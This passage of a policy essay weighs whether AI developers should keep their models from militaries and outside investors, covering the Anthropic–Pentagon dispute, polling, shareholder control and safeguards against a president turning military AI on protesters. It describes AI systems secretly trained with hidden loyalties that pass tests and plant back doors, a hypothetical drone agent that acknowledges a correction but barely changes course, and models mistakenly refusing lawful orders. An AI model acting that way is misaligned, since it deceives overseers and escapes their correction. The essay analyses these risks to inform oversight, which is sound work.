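Anthropic's main defence is that the law hasn't caught up with AI. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gives the example of personal data that agencies can buy without a warrant and combine using AI. Thompson accepts that many protections against surveillance existed only because spying on everyone took too much work. He wants Congress to pass new laws instead of leaving the decision to an executive. New laws would be better, but until Congress passes them, a contract that allows any lawful use leaves the decision to the Pentagon.

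Anthropic can also say that any seller may decline a sale. Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that forcing people to work on projects they oppose is what undemocratic countries do. Amodei accepts that the Pentagon may choose another contractor. Wiblin adds that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome contractual limits because they could restrain a less scrupulous successor.

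Thompson has a harsher argument that doesn't depend on democracy. Amodei has compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson says that if AI is that powerful, no government will let a private company decide how to use it. In his view, Anthropic must submit, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei. Wiblin replies that powerful governments may act this way, but that doesn't justify it. He also doubts that a fear of private AI armies explains the Pentagon's conduct. A government with that fear would worry about every developer, but this one punished Anthropic and signed contracts with its rivals.

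An elected government can decide what its army does while each company decides what it sells. These powers conflict only when the army has nowhere else to buy. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon lost one supplier out of many, so calling the refusal a veto over the military is an exaggeration. If every developer refused, their executives would have a veto, so the accountability objection gets stronger as voluntary exclusion becomes more effective. That objection would be much weaker if Congress imposed the exclusion by law.

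### What Americans told pollsters

Most polls during the dispute found more support for company limits than for unrestricted military access. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, commissioned a survey of 1,976 American adults two days before the Pentagon's deadline (ITIF, 2026). In it, 53% would let companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while 29% would require them to give the military full access. Among people who knew about the dispute, 50% called penalising Anthropic government overreach and 35% called it necessary for national security. Republicans leaned slightly the other way, with 44% calling it necessary and 39% calling it overreach.

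In March, Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) found that nearly half of 1,541 registered voters sided with Anthropic over Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Wiblin cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support company restrictions as to say the military should use AI however it wants. But the survey firm EMI-RS (2026) reported a fairly even split.

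People who support limits on AI don't necessarily want companies to set them. About three quarters of the 2,200 adults in a survey for ARI (2026), which campaigns for AI regulation, supported limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. Only 53% would let companies impose limits, though that figure comes from a survey that asked different questions. The public is also more divided on the weapons themselves, with Gallup finding that 48% opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons for conflicts with other countries.

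Wiblin asks whether it is democratic to deny people the restrictions they want. That's a fair question, but public support for the restrictions doesn't make Amodei accountable, because supporters couldn't vote him out if Anthropic dropped both of them.

### Who can dismiss a bad founder?

Shareholders can discipline managers somewhat as voters discipline politicians. They can replace directors, sue them for breaking their duties, and read the accounts that a listed company must publish. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small hedge fund that owned only about 0.02% of the oil company ExxonMobil, persuaded larger investors to replace three directors, arguing that the company had planned badly for a world that uses less oil. The same campaign would fail at a company whose founders hold most of the votes and oppose it.

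Outside investment spreads the profits. Pension funds and index funds invest on behalf of millions of people, so a ban on financial owners could leave more of the gains from AI with founders and early employees. Outside investment spreads control much less, because fund managers usually cast the shareholder votes.

Investors may also press a developer to release models too soon, but their interests differ. Suppose an early release would add $100 billion to a developer's value but carry a 5% chance of a disaster that costs other companies $4 trillion. The expected cost to those companies is $200 billion. A hedge fund that owns only the developer's shares would probably want the release. An index fund that owns 1% of every company would expect to gain $1 billion and lose $2 billion, so it should want a delay.

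An index fund may know too little about a model to object in time, and its managers have little reason to pay for an investigation because they compete on low fees. But excluding all financiers would exclude index funds, which are among the few owners that lose money when a developer harms everyone else. A company could instead let outside shareholders dismiss founders for fraud or for breaking safety commitments, but not for delaying a product. Courts would then have to decide whether shareholders had dismissed a founder for a permitted reason or for the delay.

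### How AI could help a small group seize power

Hibbard's fear that a small group could rule without soldiers' cooperation applies to more than robot armies. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe three ways advanced AI could make a coup possible without much human help.

A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. These systems would fire on a crowd when human soldiers might refuse. He wouldn't have to replace the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the army stood aside.

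A system that appears to serve everyone could also have a hidden loyalty. An executive might secretly train a model to behave normally in tests but help him when he needs it. If the armed forces used that model to write software for their drones, it could insert a back door for him. It might also pass the loyalty on to later models it helped train. Davidson and colleagues think such loyalties could be very hard to detect.

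A few people could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's. They could use it to plan a coup, hack into military networks, design weapons and produce propaganda. It would give them the equivalent of a huge expert staff, without the risk that someone would resign or talk to a journalist.

Presidents and generals are best placed to order AI systems that are openly loyal to them, but a secret loyalty would be easiest for a developer's leaders to build into a model. Either group could also have exclusive access to advanced AI. Keeping the army away from AI would therefore reduce the risk of a military coup but do little to prevent one led by a company's executives. It could even help the executives, because the state would have no comparable AI to detect or resist an attack.

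Claude Mythos Preview is a mild example of exclusive access. Anthropic chose to share the model with defenders, but the public had to rely on that choice.

The danger of an AI-enabled coup depends on AI becoming much more capable and on how evenly that capability spreads. No current system could replace an army, and a would-be dictator would probably face rivals with AI of their own. But waiting for proof that such a coup is possible would be risky, since a successful one might be hard to reverse.

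### What exclusion would give up

Cyber defence would be one of the clearest losses. According to Freedom Bunker, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" in May because it could find and patch software flaws. If an army couldn't use such a model on its own networks, an enemy with a similar model might find the flaws first. A civilian agency could run the model and send the army the repairs, but only if the army let the agency examine secret code.

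Armies would also lose help with ordinary work. In his February statement, Amodei listed intelligence analysis, simulation and operational planning among the military uses of Claude. Better planning could help a country stop an invasion or carry one out, and exclusion would remove that help in either case.

### Letting armies use AI under rules

The main alternative to excluding these actors is to constrain them. Armed forces could use advanced AI systems, but the systems would refuse unlawful orders, no single person could direct all of them, outsiders would audit them, and legislators would oversee the programme. Davidson and colleagues recommend similar measures for both governments and developers.

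Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, offers a more technical plan for military AI agents, which are systems that make plans and carry them out with software tools. It covers six ways in which a commander could lose control:

- An agent misunderstands an order.
- It accepts a correction but hardly changes what it does.
- It trusts its own evidence over the commander's judgment.
- Its small steps add up to something irreversible.
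- The commander's picture of what it is doing goes out of date.
- One faulty agent sets off others in a group.

Each danger gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is safest, and the lowest becomes the overall Control Quality Score, so five good scores can't offset a bad one. If the overall score is below 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions, and below 0.2 they must stop acting on their own. Each agent also has a budget for steps that are hard to undo, and must ask a human for permission to continue once it has used up that budget.

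Sahoo illustrates the plan with eight imaginary drones watching a river crossing. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds them false sensor data, which three of them treat as real, and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander tells them to ignore the false target. One drone acknowledges the order but shifts only 40% of its sensor time away from that target, which lowers the score to 0.58 and triggers the limit on irreversible actions. The commander then resets the drone's beliefs about the target, and by minute 45 the score is back to 0.86.

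This would be useful if it worked in combat, but the example is invented. A real army would need a reliable way to measure, for instance, how far an agent's understanding of an order differs from what the commander meant.

The score also measures whether agents obey orders, not whether those orders are lawful. A group of drones that perfectly followed an order to arrest opposition politicians could score close to 1. Sahoo's plan requires agents to defer to an operator's explicit override unless the override would violate a built-in safety constraint, so protection against a coup depends on who writes those constraints. The plan divides responsibility among developers, procurement agencies, commanders, national regulators and international bodies, which could help, but a president may control three of these five groups.

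Refusals also create a practical problem, because a model may refuse lawful orders by mistake. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 orders are unlawful, and a model refuses 99% of the unlawful orders and 1% of the lawful ones. It will refuse about 10 unlawful orders and 100 lawful ones, and commanders would soon assume that any refusal was an error. A rule that applied only to orders against people inside the country would cause far fewer mistaken refusals during a foreign war.

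### An order against opponents at home

Suppose a president orders the army to use AI to identify the organisers of a protest movement, track them and help soldiers detain them.

| Safeguard | How it could stop the order | How the president could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Excluding the army from advanced AI | The army has no frontier model to use | Use a public model, simpler software or the police |
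| A model that refuses unlawful orders | It won't compile the list of organisers | Find lawyers who call the order lawful, or order a more obedient model |
| Approval by two officials | Either one can say no | Dismiss the one who objects |
| Outside audit | Inspectors find the order in the records | Classify the records or act before anyone reads them |
| Legislative oversight | Congress cuts funding or impeaches the president | Rely on allies in Congress |

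Excluding the army from control of advanced AI works badly unless the ban also covers the police. But a ban is easier to inspect than rules on use, because an inspector only has to find out whether the army has the model, not how it used it. Rules on use leave the army with a powerful system, and a later government could remove the rules and keep the system.

A refusal rule depends heavily on the law it refers to. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally stops the army from enforcing domestic law, but the Insurrection Act lets a president send in troops in some circumstances. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon bans domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". A president who invoked the Insurrection Act could argue that this exception applied. The contract's ban on deliberately tracking Americans might still block part of the president's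 order, and OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms.

The safeguards work better together. To get around them, a president might have to replace the model, dismiss an official and hide the records, and each step would involve people who could refuse or warn others. The most useful addition would be a rule that nobody can change a military model's refusals without the consent of someone the president can't dismiss.

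Suppose a developer's chief executive orders the company's best model to find damaging secrets about senators who plan to regulate the company. Excluding the military would not stop him, and excluding investors would remove some of the people who might dismiss him. Other safeguards could still work if they applied inside the company. Its models would have to refuse him as they would any customer, and outside auditors would need to see what he had asked for.

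Limits on power also need a legislature willing to enforce them. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that Congress has done too little to check the Pentagon since January 2025, and that the administration has disputed or refused to follow some of the limits Congress passed. Congress can respond by withholding money, investigating or impeaching.

Democrats are due to take over both chambers in January 2027 and have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon and its contracts, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) calls for rules in the annual defence act for 2027, which Congress had not settled by mid-November. Even a determined Congress would probably need weeks to cut off funding, while soldiers with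 a list of names and addresses could detain the organisers in one night.
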